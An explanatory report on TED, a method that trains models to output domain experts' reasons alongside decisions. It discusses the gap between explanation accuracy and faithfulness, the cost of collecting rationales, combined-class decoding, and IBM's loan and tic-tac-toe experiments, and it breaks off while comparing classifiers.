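# Teaching a model to explain its decisions with reasons supplied by domain experts, and whether those explanations are faithful

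## What it means to teach a model its explanations

Teaching explanations means training a machine-learning model on domain experts' decisions and reasons so that it outputs both a decision and a reason for each new case. The experts, such as loan officers or dermatologists, decide a set of past cases and write down their reason for each decision. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) named the approach TED, short for Teaching Explanations for Decisions. The same eight IBM researchers presented a simpler version at a conference on AI and ethics in January 2019.

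That later paper, *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019), compares the method to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through applications with the newcomer, giving the right action for each (approve or reject) and a reason, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". After enough examples, the newcomer handles applications alone and explains the decisions with reasons learned from the supervisor. A TED model learns in much the same way from a file of cases. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a manager will normally assume that an officer who gives "insufficient salary" as the reason looked at the salary, but nobody can assume that of a model.

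In this report, a taught explanation is one that a model outputs because people trained it on explanations they had supplied. The teacher is the expert who supplies the labels and reasons, and a rationale is the reason the teacher gives for a label. The consumer is the person who reads the model's explanation, and may be the teacher, a colleague of the teacher or someone else.

### From pairs to triples

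TED is a small change to supervised learning, the standard method of fitting a model to examples with known answers. Each example pairs a set of features X, the facts the model receives, with a label Y. For a loan, X might include the applicant's salary, debts and time in their current job, and Y would be "approve" or "reject". A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the recorded labels. The aim is for the model to also label applications outside the training data correctly. Formally, the algorithm estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given features x.

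TED adds a third part, E, the explanation. Each example becomes a triple (X, Y, E), such as an applicant's details, "reject" and "insufficient salary". Codella and colleagues wrote the new target as

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) p(e | x, y)

The left side is the probability that an expert who saw application x would record both decision y and reason e. The right side splits it into the probability of the decision, which is the ordinary prediction problem, and the probability that the expert would give reason e for that decision on that application. Suppose experts reject 55% of applications like x, citing insufficient salary in 60% of those rejections and too much debt in the other 40%. The pair "reject, insufficient salary" then has probability 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, and "reject, too much debt" has probability 0.22. If all the approvals carry the same reason, that pair has probability 0.45. The most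 likely decision is then "reject", but the most likely pair is an approval, so a designer has to choose which of the two the system should follow.

The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any joint distribution and does not require a model to compute the label before the explanation. The simplest version of TED uses an ordinary classifier with one class for each pair of label and explanation, while other versions compute the two separately. Every term in the equation refers to applications, decisions and reasons in the experts' records, not to the model's own computation.

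E can take almost any form. Hind and colleagues allow a number, text, an image or a video, as long as each distinct explanation has its own identifier. E does not have to mention the features. An officer might write that the information in an application "is not trustworthy", a judgement that may rest on a combination of entries and corresponds to no single one. Codella and colleagues expected the method to matter most where the features mean nothing to people. One of their datasets describes molecules by roughly 5,000 chemical measurements, and they used human ratings of the smell, such as "musky" or "burnt", as the explanations for how pleasant it was.

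Researchers had put rationales into training data long before TED. Omar Zaidan and Jason Eisner did so in 2007 to make text classifiers more accurate. TED included explanations for a different purpose, to teach the model to output them.

### Explaining from the outside in

Most work on explainable AI starts with a model and tries to find out how it reaches its decisions. Post-hoc methods do this after training. The most common is feature attribution, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes as assigning each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. A rejected applicant might see a large negative score beside "salary" and a small positive one beside "years in job". Another method fits a surrogate, a simple model such as a short set of rules, to the complicated model's decisions. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019),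 a guide to IBM's explanation software, puts TED in a separate category, "self-explaining", because the model outputs an explanation for each case, though its workings may remain opaque.

In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) call the usual approach "inside out", from model to consumer, and TED "outside in". They object that the usual approach builds explanations from the model's inputs, which may mean little to the person reading them. For example, if a lender's model relies on a proprietary risk score, telling an applicant that this score counted against them is correct but not very helpful.

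The argument for the opposite approach started from law. European data-protection rules call for "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, and Hind and colleagues adopted a reading by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles that the audience must be able to understand this information and act on it. They then set three requirements. An explanation should justify the decision in a way that increases trust in it, often by including something the reader can check. It should be no more complex than the reader can handle, so an equation may suit a statistician but not a borrower. It should also use the terms of the domain, as a physician expects of a diagnosis.

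They also distinguished four groups of readers:

- People who decide with the system's help, such as physicians, judges and loan officers, want grounds for confidence in a recommendation, and perhaps some insight for their next decision. They need the domain's vocabulary but have little patience for complexity.
- People whom the decision affects, such as patients and loan applicants, want to know whether the treatment was fair and what they could change to get a different result. They need the plainest language of all.
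- Regulators want to know that the process is safe and fair, and evidence about the training data and the overall procedure may satisfy them.
- The engineers who build the system want to find its faults, and can use a detailed account of its inner workings.

On this view, inside-out methods serve engineers well but give everyone else, at best, raw material for an explanation. Hind and colleagues based this argument on earlier literature and did not test it on readers. Later studies partly support it. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several post-hoc explanations of an automated credit decision, including feature attributions. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, although the study had only nine questionnaires and six interviews. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) mostly understood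 what feature attributions show, but four also took a feature's score as a sign of which way to change that feature, which the score does not indicate.

In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), eight participants described feature-based explanations as helpful and clear, and twelve thought rule-based ones were useful and easy to understand. These are opinions, and people often overestimate how well they understand a model, but the responses are still evidence against the claim that inside-out explanations always fail non-specialists.

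TED has domain experts write the explanations. Hind and colleagues say this guarantees that the explanations match the complexity and "mental model" of the domain, meaning roughly how people in the field think its decisions work. The guarantee holds when the reader resembles the expert. A loan officer should have no trouble with reasons written by other loan officers, but an applicant might, and Hind and colleagues suggest keeping several versions of an explanation for readers of different sophistication. Arya and colleagues recommend TED only for the loan officer. For the rejected applicant, they choose a method that finds which changes to the application would alter the model's decision, and for a bank executive, a surrogate of the whole model.

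The method has other advantages for an organisation. Since a TED model outputs only reasons that appear in its training data, a bank can list in advance every ground on which it will refuse a loan. An expert who must write down a reason may notice that a biased decision is hard to justify. The bank can also explain its decisions without disclosing anything about its model, but this means the explanations may contain no information about the model.

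### Three questions about one rejected loan

Suppose a bank sets aside some applications to test its TED model. One applicant earns little and lives in a poor district. The officer who handled the file recorded "reject" and "insufficient salary", and the model outputs the same decision and reason. Judging whether the explanation is good requires checking three different things.

One is whether the explanation equals the expert's. Here it does. Explanation accuracy is the share of test cases in which this happens:

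explanation accuracy = (test cases where the predicted explanation equals the recorded one) / (all test cases)

Explanation accuracy is the share of test cases in which the model gives the recorded explanation, just as label accuracy is the share in which it gives the correct label. Hind and colleagues count the measure among TED's strengths. Researchers have no agreed way to score how useful an explanation is, but a TED dataset already contains explanations, so the model's outputs can be marked right or wrong against them. They reported more than 96% on two artificial tasks. However, if the model outputs "salary too low" and the record has "insufficient salary", the case counts as an error unless someone has merged the two. The measure also counts a poor reason as correct if it matches the one the teacher recorded.

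An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, or if it resembles one they would give themselves. The applicant would probably find "insufficient salary" plausible, because they know their salary and can see why a bank would care about it. Unlike explanation accuracy, plausibility varies from reader to reader. If the officer had recorded "revolving burden above threshold", a model that reproduced the phrase would be just as accurate, but most applicants would not understand it. An explanation can also be plausible without being true. Hind and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple, general and coherent explanations even to more probable ones. They took this as support for simple explanations, but it is equally a reason for caution about how readily people accept them.

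The model may not have used salary in its decision at all. Low earners in the bank's records might cluster in certain districts, and the model might have learned to use the district both to reject applicants and to output "insufficient salary". If so, it would still reject this applicant if the salary on the form were tripled and the address stayed the same. Its explanation would be accurate and plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation correctly describes what drove the model's own decision. The faithful explanation here would be "lives in a poor district", which would score zero for explanation accuracy.

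Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is similar to TED. It is a component that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions, and they say it offers "no faithfulness guarantee". Their component is separate and works after the decision, whereas TED trains for decision and reason together, but the problem remains. Training still scores the explanation by its agreement with the expert's record, and a model can reach agreement using any pattern that predicts the expert's reasons in the data. If the model has learned the officers' actual rule about salary, its explanation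 is both accurate and faithful. Checking this requires a separate test, such as changing the salary and seeing whether the decision changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not judge faithfulness by comparing a model's explanations with human ones, the comparison behind TED's main measure, because people write down what a model should have considered. Researchers should not rely on readers' opinions either, since a reader who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how it reached any answer.

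They also asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will always miss some cases. There is no settled way to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers approach through proxies, with conclusions that can vary by task or model.

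Hind and colleagues, who invented TED, did not promise that its explanations would be faithful. They write that the method "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model" and instead aims to replicate that of a human user of the domain. This slightly overstates what TED can do, because the training data contain the expert's conclusions and stated reasons but not the thinking that connects them. The aim is still coherent. Codella and colleagues define an explanation as information that a person can use to verify an output, and "insufficient salary" meets that definition regardless of what happened inside the model. A loan officer can look up the salary, compare it with the bank's policy and overrule the model if the reason does not hold.

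According to TED's own list, applicants want to know whether the decision was fair and what they could change to get a different one. If the model rejects people by district, the explanation "insufficient salary" misleads them on both points. It hides the unfair reason for the rejection and leads them to seek a higher salary and reapply, even though the model will reject them again. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, require explanations to be honest as well as understandable, but none of TED's three requirements is equivalent to honesty. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to have in that case.

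## Collecting explanations from domain experts

A teacher can supply a rationale in several forms, and the form affects how long the rationale takes to produce, how easily someone can check it, and what a model can learn from it.

### Forms of rationale

The simplest form of explanation is a reason code, an entry in a fixed list. In a 2020 experiment, Hind and colleagues used codes to explain why a company was at risk of losing certain employees. The list included "promotion lag", "disappointing evaluation" and "mid-career crisis", and each at-risk employee got one code.

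An expert can also use an agreed vocabulary to pick out the features that support a decision. In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, clinicians recorded findings using terms from a shared labelling scheme instead of their usual free text. Those findings were labels, but findings like these become rationales when a doctor uses them to justify a diagnosis, as dermatologists have done for melanoma.

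Annotators can also mark the evidence itself, without choosing from a list of reasons. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to highlight phrases in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, such as "the romance was enchanting". In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 99,125 highlights that specialists had made in pathology reports to mark evidence of where a cancer started. The highlights averaged about 14 words, in reports of nearly 600. In images, annotators can outline the evidence. For *On the construction of a large-scale database*, nuclear medicine doctors traced 3,511 areas of poor blood flow in 1,500 lung studies.

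Free-text explanations can include facts that the input does not contain. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, give an example from e-SNLI, a collection of about 569,000 sentence pairs with explanations. One sentence describes a dog running on a race track, the other describes it running around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". The explanation reads "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Highlighting words in the input could not express this, because neither sentence mentions where race tracks are.

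Finally, a teacher can group cases that seem alike without naming what they share. Codella and colleagues took images of skin lesions that a non-expert had sorted by appearance and used each image's group as its explanation. This works for similarities that are hard to put into words, but the reader has to work out from the examples what the cases share.

### One list at three levels of detail

The retention experiment also shows how one set of reason codes can serve readers who want different amounts of detail. The basic list has eight reasons. Splitting some of them by part of the company gives 16, and a further split gives 26. For an employee who has waited too long for promotion, the three versions might read:

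- 8 reasons: "promotion lag"
- 16 reasons: "promotion lag, organisation 1"
- 26 reasons: "promotion lag, organisation 1, position 2"

If a teacher records the longest version of an explanation, software can produce the two shorter ones by dropping detail. An executive could then read the eight broad reasons while a personnel specialist reads all 26. The added detail in this list comes from fields already in the employee's record, so software could also restore it later. But detail that only the teacher knows, such as which manager blocked the promotion, has to go into the list from the start.

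The broad reasons are also more stable than the facts behind them. "Promotion lag" means that the employee thinks their last promotion was too long ago. The number of months that counts as too long can vary by organisation and position, and the company can change it without changing the reason. Splitting the reasons into more specific ones, such as "promotion lag, organisation 1", leaves fewer training examples for each and doesn't help a reader who doesn't understand "promotion lag".

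### What rationales cost

Hind and colleagues wrote in 2020 that giving an explanation along with a label adds "negligible overhead", citing earlier studies. Two of those studies timed the work, and their results disagree.

Zaidan and colleagues drew 150 film reviews at random and divided them into three sets of 50. For one set, annotators only judged whether each review was positive or negative. For another, they were given the answer and marked rationales for it. For the last, they did both. Two of the researchers did the tasks in a pilot, and two paid students did them in a more controlled version. Labelling with rationales took the students 1.6 and 4.5 times as long as labelling alone, and the researchers 1.9 and 2.4 times as long. The paper fairly describes this as roughly double for everyone except the slowest student, though doubling the time is still a meaningful increase.

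The same timings are more encouraging for TED in another respect, because all four annotators were faster when they did both jobs at once than when they did them separately, although one saved only about 4%. Annotators have to find some evidence to judge a review, so marking it straight away saves a second search. Zaidan and colleagues also considered their task close to a worst case, since annotators marked between 5 and 11 phrases on average to support a single yes-or-no label. Choosing one reason code should take much less time.

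*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence that supporting a judgement with an excerpt takes annotators almost no extra work. Paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some gave only a rating, while others also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Each version collected five judgements on each of 700 pages. Experienced workers took 27 seconds for a rating alone and 29 seconds for a rating with an excerpt.

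"Experienced" here means people who completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgements. Even they were slower at first on the version with excerpts and needed practice to catch up. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) give a longer account of the experiment in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. They acknowledge that paying both groups five cents per task may have affected the comparison. They suggest that the film-review task took longer because it asked for more rationales, or because its annotators chose them more carefully.

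Asking for a reason also improved the ratings. A single worker's relevant-or-not judgement matched the official one 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. Agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. McDonnell and colleagues got these gains without using the excerpts themselves. They had predicted an improvement because someone who must supply evidence has to read the page. Kutlu and colleagues checked part of the data and found that both experienced and inexperienced workers had improved. An expert who already reads every file carefully has less room to improve, so a bank should not expect a gain of 15 percentage points from its loan officers.

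*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives a newer, higher estimate for images: a crowd worker's label costs 1.2 cents, while marking the important region costs 3.6 cents, three times as much. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to choose between chatbot replies and then talk through their reasons while watching a replay of their own work. This commentary took more effort to collect than automatic logs of their on-screen actions, but it was more useful for predicting each annotator's other choices.

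Recent studies in medicine and law report how long experts took, but not how long the same experts would have needed for labels alone:

- In *MedPAIR* (2025), physician trainees answered a medical question and then rated the relevance of every sentence in the patient's description. The two steps together took 3.28 minutes on average.
- The doctors who outlined lung scans averaged 3.5 minutes per case, with a median of 1.7.
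- Medical experts in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) needed about 20 minutes to assess one health claim, at $22 to $35 an hour. That comes to roughly $7 to $12 per claim.
- For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), lawyers spent about an hour on each court decision, although they were judging passages that software had selected and not writing reasons of their own.

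These figures don't show whether the extra work is negligible for an expert. If a lawyer needs an hour to read a decision, ticking a reason afterwards would add very little time, but marking every relevant passage could add a lot. Experts are also hard to find and keep. The lung-scan project lost five of its eight junior doctors because of unsatisfactory annotations or schedule clashes. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, which collected only labels, ten of fifteen clinicians quit and annotating 300 notes took about 15 months.

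One way to avoid the cost is to collect reasons during work that experts already do. In Metzner and colleagues' data, cancer specialists were checking about a tenth of the reports that software had coded automatically. When they disagreed with the software's diagnosis, they entered the right one and highlighted the evidence for it. But data collected this way contains mainly cases that the software got wrong, which may not resemble the rest.

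### Duplicates and disagreements

If teachers can word their own reasons, the list soon fills with near-duplicates such as "insufficient salary" and "salary too low". Hind and colleagues suggest giving teachers better tools or a restricted language to write in. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend running a pilot study to see how people naturally explain the task, then building into the form any structure that emerges. Earlier, e-SNLI had taken the opposite approach and filtered out explanations that matched 56 stock phrasings considered uninformative. The remaining explanations still largely followed 28 templates, because the task allows only a limited range of reasons.

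When no entry on a fixed list fits, teachers may choose the nearest one. The chest X-ray study warns that a labelling scheme could bias what clinicians record, compared with the free text they are used to. An "other" box with space to write would at least reveal gaps in the list.

Repetition can also be a sign of carelessness. In CoS-E, a collection of explanations for common-sense questions, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single worker was probably responsible. A model trained on such data could score well on explanation accuracy by learning when to repeat the sentence.

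Careful annotators also disagree, more often about reasons than about labels. Each pair of film-review annotators agreed on 92% to 97% of the labels. One student marked twice as many rationales as another, so when they agreed on a label, the first had marked 70% of the second's rationales, but the second had marked only 42% of the first's. These figures count any overlap, even a single word. The two authors once marked some of the same words as evidence for opposite verdicts, including a sentence that praised a film "even with its numerous flaws".

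Experts agree more on some kinds of reasons than on others. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), annotators agreed almost perfectly on which passages argued from earlier cases, but agreement on three other categories was low. The paper also reports that many studies of legal text use only one annotator or do not report agreement. Measured agreement also depends on the metric. *PROSLEX* (2026) compares two legal experts' explanations by the longest sequence of words they share, so two experts who gave the same reason in different words would appear to disagree.

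When experts give different reasons for the same decision, a senior expert or a majority vote usually determines which one to keep. This makes the training data consistent but can discard a good reason. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that many cases have several correct explanations, and advise collecting more than one. If only one is kept, a model that gives the discarded reason scores zero for explanation accuracy, even if both reasons were sound.

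### What teachers leave out

People rarely write down what they take for granted. A loan officer who rejects an application for "too much existing debt" will not add that the income was ordinary, although the same debt might be acceptable on a high income. Legal reasoning has similar gaps. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), trained annotators could insert conclusions that a court's argument relied on but did not state. In one comparison of 64 places, both annotators added a conclusion in 2, only one did in 21, and neither did in 41. They agreed in 67% of all places, mostly because neither added anything, but in only 9% of the 23 places where at least one added a conclusion.

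Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured how models' predictions are affected when people mark only part of the evidence. In one example, a person marked the evidence that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 but left out the album's title. A reader can supply the title, but when the model received only the marked words, the probability it gave to its original answer fell by 0.995. In another, a comment contained two insults and the annotator marked one. Deleting the marked insult changed the model's probability by only 0.001 because the other was still there.

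Instructions account for some of this. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything, whereas the people who marked insults had been asked to find them all. Other omissions are unavoidable, because there is nothing to highlight in a comment that contains no insult or in a loan application approved because nothing was wrong with it. A reason code can record that absence. In the retention data, every employee who was not at risk has the explanation "No Risk".

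### Reasons added later, or for someone else

TED works best when the same person gives the decision and the reason together. Many organisations have years of recorded decisions without reasons, and the people who made them may have left or no longer remember why. Software can fill in missing reasons, but only after someone has written them for some of the cases.

Explanations are even harder to collect when the label records an event rather than a decision. Suppose a borrower defaulted on a bank loan. The application may show high debt, but the borrower may have stopped paying because of an illness two years after applying. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a default from the application alone is not trivial. A loan officer can say why they would have rejected the application, but those reasons explain a rejection rather than the default.

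A second expert may disagree with a label even when the label is a decision. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explanation from someone unsure of the label is at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess. They advise collecting the label and the explanation from the same person or, failing that, asking the explainer whether they accept the label. They also doubt that people can explain every task well, even after intensive training, and give predicting reoffending as an example.

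Experts need to know who will read their explanations. A cancer specialist's highlights help another specialist check a code, but they may mean little to the patient. Researchers often reuse rationales for purposes the writers did not intend. One reading-comprehension dataset contains highlights that were originally collected to check that each question required several sentences to answer. Telling experts who the readers will be takes almost no effort and can avoid rewriting thousands of explanations later.

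### Rules in place of experts

Early TED studies mostly avoided these problems by using written rules, rather than experts, to supply the explanations. Hind and colleagues said they did so because datasets with suitable explanations were not readily available. Wiegreffe and Marasović found 65 text datasets with explanations by 2021, though fewer than ten list experts among their annotators. Loan files with officers' reasons were less readily available.

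For their loan experiment, Hind and colleagues took about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit, with records of who had fallen seriously behind on payments. They used two short rules, learned from the data by an algorithm, that set limits on quantities such as the applicant's debt. An applicant who met either rule counted as good. The explanation was the rule the applicant met, or the conditions they failed. Because the rules predicted the actual outcomes only 72% of the time, the researchers changed the labels to match the rules wherever the two disagreed. The resulting data is semi-synthetic, since the applications are real but the labels and explanations come from rules. A model trained on it learns to apply the rules, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict defaults.

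The retention rules drew more on expertise, because one of the researchers, a manager with 17 years' experience, wrote them with some help from an algorithm. Other developers have derived concepts from a company's old fraud rules. But fixed rules leave out much of what makes human explanations difficult, such as officers misreading a file or giving two different reasons for the same application. Fixed rules also use only the recorded fields, so they cannot reproduce an officer's sense that an application "is not trustworthy". The explanation accuracies above 96% in the first TED experiments measure how well a model can recover a few simple rules from thousands of consistent examples.

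In 2020, Hind and colleagues put some of the error and disagreement back. One method made the limits in the rules uncertain, to imitate officers with different ideas of what counts as high debt. If the limit is t and the applicant's debt is x, the chance that an officer treats the debt as within the limit is

P(within limit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − x) / s))

where s sets how widely officers differ. With a limit of 60% and s equal to 5 percentage points, a debt of 65% would count as within the limit about 27% of the time, and a debt of 80% only about 2% of the time. A second method occasionally moved a value into the neighbouring category, such as from "medium" to "high", as if the officer had misread it.

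Rules make such experiments possible, because the researchers know the correct explanation and can choose how much error to add. But the simulated officers all follow the same rules and differ only slightly. Real officers might look at different parts of the file, or share a prejudice that none of them would write down as a reason.

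## One class for each pair of label and explanation

The simplest way to build a TED model is to merge each label with its explanation into one class, then train an ordinary classifier, a model that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. This combined-class method needs no new learning algorithm. Hind and colleagues call it the Cartesian product approach, after the mathematical name for the set of all pairs with one item from each of two lists.

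### Encode, train, decode

Their example is a hypothetical system that recommends cancer treatments, trained on data from eight patients. Without explanations, the data would contain three classes: treatments A, B and C. For TED, the doctors also record one of five reasons for each choice.

| Patients | Treatment | Reason | Combined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
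| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

The method has three steps:

1. Encode: software replaces each treatment and reason with a combined class, so the three original classes become five.
2. Train: any classification algorithm learns to predict the combined class from the patient's features.
3. Decode: when the classifier outputs a class such as B3 for a new patient, software splits it back into "treatment B" and "reason 3".

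Three treatments and five reasons could form 15 pairs, but only five occur in the data. The classifier has no class for the other ten, so it can never recommend treatment C for reason 1. Similarly, a bank's system could not output "approve" with the reason "too much existing debt" unless an officer had recorded that pair. Even when a reason fits the decision, it may not be faithful to how the classifier reached that decision.

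Merging the classes also discards some information, because a standard algorithm treats A1 and A2 as unrelated even though they stand for the same treatment. During training, predicting A2 instead of A1 (right treatment, wrong reason) usually counts as an equally bad error as predicting C5. Hind and colleagues suggest that hierarchical classification algorithms might do better, since they can use the fact that A1 and A2 both belong to A.

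Each class also has fewer training examples. Treatment A has four patients, but A1 has only two. With free-text reasons, almost every case could have its own class, leaving the classifier nothing to generalise from. The method therefore suits short lists of reasons that recur often, such as reason codes.

### When the most likely pair gives the less likely decision

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for one loan applicant:

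- refuse, high debt: 0.30
- refuse, short credit history: 0.25
- approve, meets all criteria: 0.45

The system outputs the most likely pair and approves the loan, although the refusal pairs have a total probability of 0.55. A classifier trained on the same decisions without reasons would probably refuse this applicant, so adding reasons to the training data has changed the decision.

A developer can avoid this by choosing the decision first:

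ŷ = argmax_y Σ_e p(y, e | x)

ê = argmax_e p(ŷ, e | x)

The first line adds up the probabilities of all pairs that share a decision and picks the decision with the largest total. The second picks the most likely reason for that decision. Here the result is "refuse, high debt".

Summing has a drawback too, since it can make explanations less accurate. If the probabilities are right, the most likely pair matches the officer's decision 45% of the time, and matches both the decision and the reason 45% of the time. Summing first raises the match on decisions to 55% but lowers the match on both to 30%.

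The same choice arises whenever a prediction has several parts. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) explains that a system should choose the most likely value of each part separately if the goal is to get as many parts right as possible, but the most likely combination if the goal is to get the whole combination right. *MLCBART* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments, where methods that predicted labels jointly got more whole combinations right and methods that predicted each label on its own generally got more individual labels right.

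However, choosing the decision and the reason separately would give the loan applicant a refusal with a reason for approval. The most likely decision is "refuse", but the most likely reason, taken alone, is "meets all criteria", with a probability of 0.45. Choosing the decision first, and then a reason that goes with it, avoids this contradiction.

For a bank, getting the decision right probably matters more than matching the officer's reason, so summing looks like the better default. IBM's open-source explanation toolkit, AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), includes the combined-class method but does not provide summing. According to *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers*, AIX360's documentation for this group of methods, the developer may supply any classifier that has a "fit" function to train it and a "predict" function to return a class. Neither function has to return probabilities,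 so the software has nothing to add up. A developer who wants to sum would need to use a classifier that outputs probabilities and write some extra code.

The problem gets worse when one decision has many more reasons than the other. Suppose officers would refuse an applicant 80% of the time, for any of five equally likely reasons. Each refusal pair then has a probability of 0.16, so a single approval pair with a probability of 0.20 is the most likely pair. The retention list has many reasons for risk but only one entry for "No Risk", so a system could overlook at-risk employees in the same way.

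This happens only when the reason is uncertain. If a fixed rule determines which reason goes with each application, one refusal pair has nearly all the refusal probability, and both ways of decoding usually agree. The first TED experiments used fixed rules, so they could not show how much damage the problem does.

### Tic-tac-toe

Hind and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in 2019. One was choosing a move in tic-tac-toe. They took all 4,520 legal positions in which the game was not over and used four rules, applied in order, to give each a preferred move and a reason:

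- "Win": complete three in a row.
- "Block": stop the opponent from completing three in a row next turn.
- "Threat": make two in a row with the third square empty.
- "Empty": take a free square, preferring the centre, then corners, then sides.

The rules do not always produce the best move, but for the test the model only has to reproduce them. Any of the nine squares can go with any of the four reasons, which gives 36 combined classes. The input is 19 yes-or-no values that record where each player's marks are and whose turn it is.

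The researchers trained a small neural network on 90% of the positions and tested it on the rest. A network trained on moves alone chose the preferred move 96.5% of the time. A network trained on both moves and reasons chose it 97.4% of the time and got both the move and the reason right 96.3% of the time, so it almost always gave the right reason when it chose the right move.

The improvement in label accuracy is weak evidence. The test set contained about 452 positions, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points is about four more correct moves. Hind and colleagues did not report how much the result would vary with a different data split or another training run. The more reliable finding is that going from 9 classes to 36 did not noticeably harm the network's choice of moves.

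### Loan records with altered labels

The other 2019 task used the roughly 10,000 home-equity credit applications whose labels and explanations came from two short rules. An applicant with at least 23 satisfactory credit agreements counted as good if their external risk score was at least 70 and their revolving debt, such as credit card debt, was at most 63% of their limit. Applicants with fewer agreements needed a score of at least 76, but their debt could reach 78% of their limit.

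These rules produced eight explanations. Two were for good applicants, one for each rule they could meet. The other six were for bad applicants, three for each rule: the risk score was too low, the debt was too high, or both. An applicant with 30 satisfactory agreements, a score of 65 and debt at 40% of the limit would fail the rule for longer records because of the score. Each explanation belongs to only one label, so a model that predicts the explanation also predicts the label.

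The researchers used a random forest that combined the outputs of 100 decision trees. Trained on labels alone, it reached a label accuracy of 99.2%. Trained on explanations as well, it reached 99.6%, half as many label errors, with an explanation accuracy of 99.4%. The improvement in label accuracy fits other evidence that rationales can help a classifier learn.

These figures measure agreement with the labels after the researchers had changed about 2,800 of the 10,000 to match the rules. The rules predicted actual repayment 72% of the time, so a model that agrees with them 99.6% of the time would also be right about repayment roughly 72% of the time. The original task is hard for any model. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), a review of the toolkit's first two years, put the best accuracy achieved on it at around 74%.

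Hind and colleagues acknowledged that the way they generated the data may have made the accuracies artificially high. They concluded that a model can reach very high explanation accuracy when explanations follow simple logic. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show why one would train a forest to imitate two rules instead of applying them directly.

The rules had already won a competition for explainable models run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. According to Arya and colleagues, data scientists saw each model's explanations without its predictions and had to work out the predictions. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. A bank with these rules could apply them directly, and the explanations would be faithful because the rules would be making the decisions. Replacing the rules with a 100-tree forest removes that guarantee. TED is more useful where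 experts can decide and explain individual cases but cannot write down complete rules, a situation this experiment did not test.

### More reasons and noisier records

In 2020, Hind and colleagues tested how the combined-class method performs when there are more explanations and when some are inconsistent or missing. They again used written rules, for both the loan applications and the retention data.

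For the loans, they removed the external risk score, which made explanations harder to understand, and had an algorithm learn new rules. They then rounded the limits to make them look more like a person's. The new rules approved an applicant in either of two situations:

- Debt was at most 60% of the limit, more than 85% of credit agreements had never been delinquent, accounts were more than four years old on average, and there had been no delinquency in the past year.
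- Debt was at most 40% of the limit, and nobody had made a credit inquiry about the applicant in the past two years.

These rules matched actual repayment 71% of the time, about as often as the old ones. The basic version had nine explanations, two for approvals and seven for refusals. Each refusal explanation listed just enough failures to show why the applicant met neither rule. "High debt" was enough by itself because debt above 60% breaks both rules. The researchers increased the total to more than 30 explanations by listing further failures, so a high-debt applicant might also learn that their credit history was too short.

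The researchers compared four kinds of classifier. Random forest and LightGBM both combine decision trees, and LightGBM adds its trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, and a support vector machine finds boundaries between classes. The researchers expected the tree-based classifiers to do better because a decision tree is itself a series of tests such as "is debt above 60%?".

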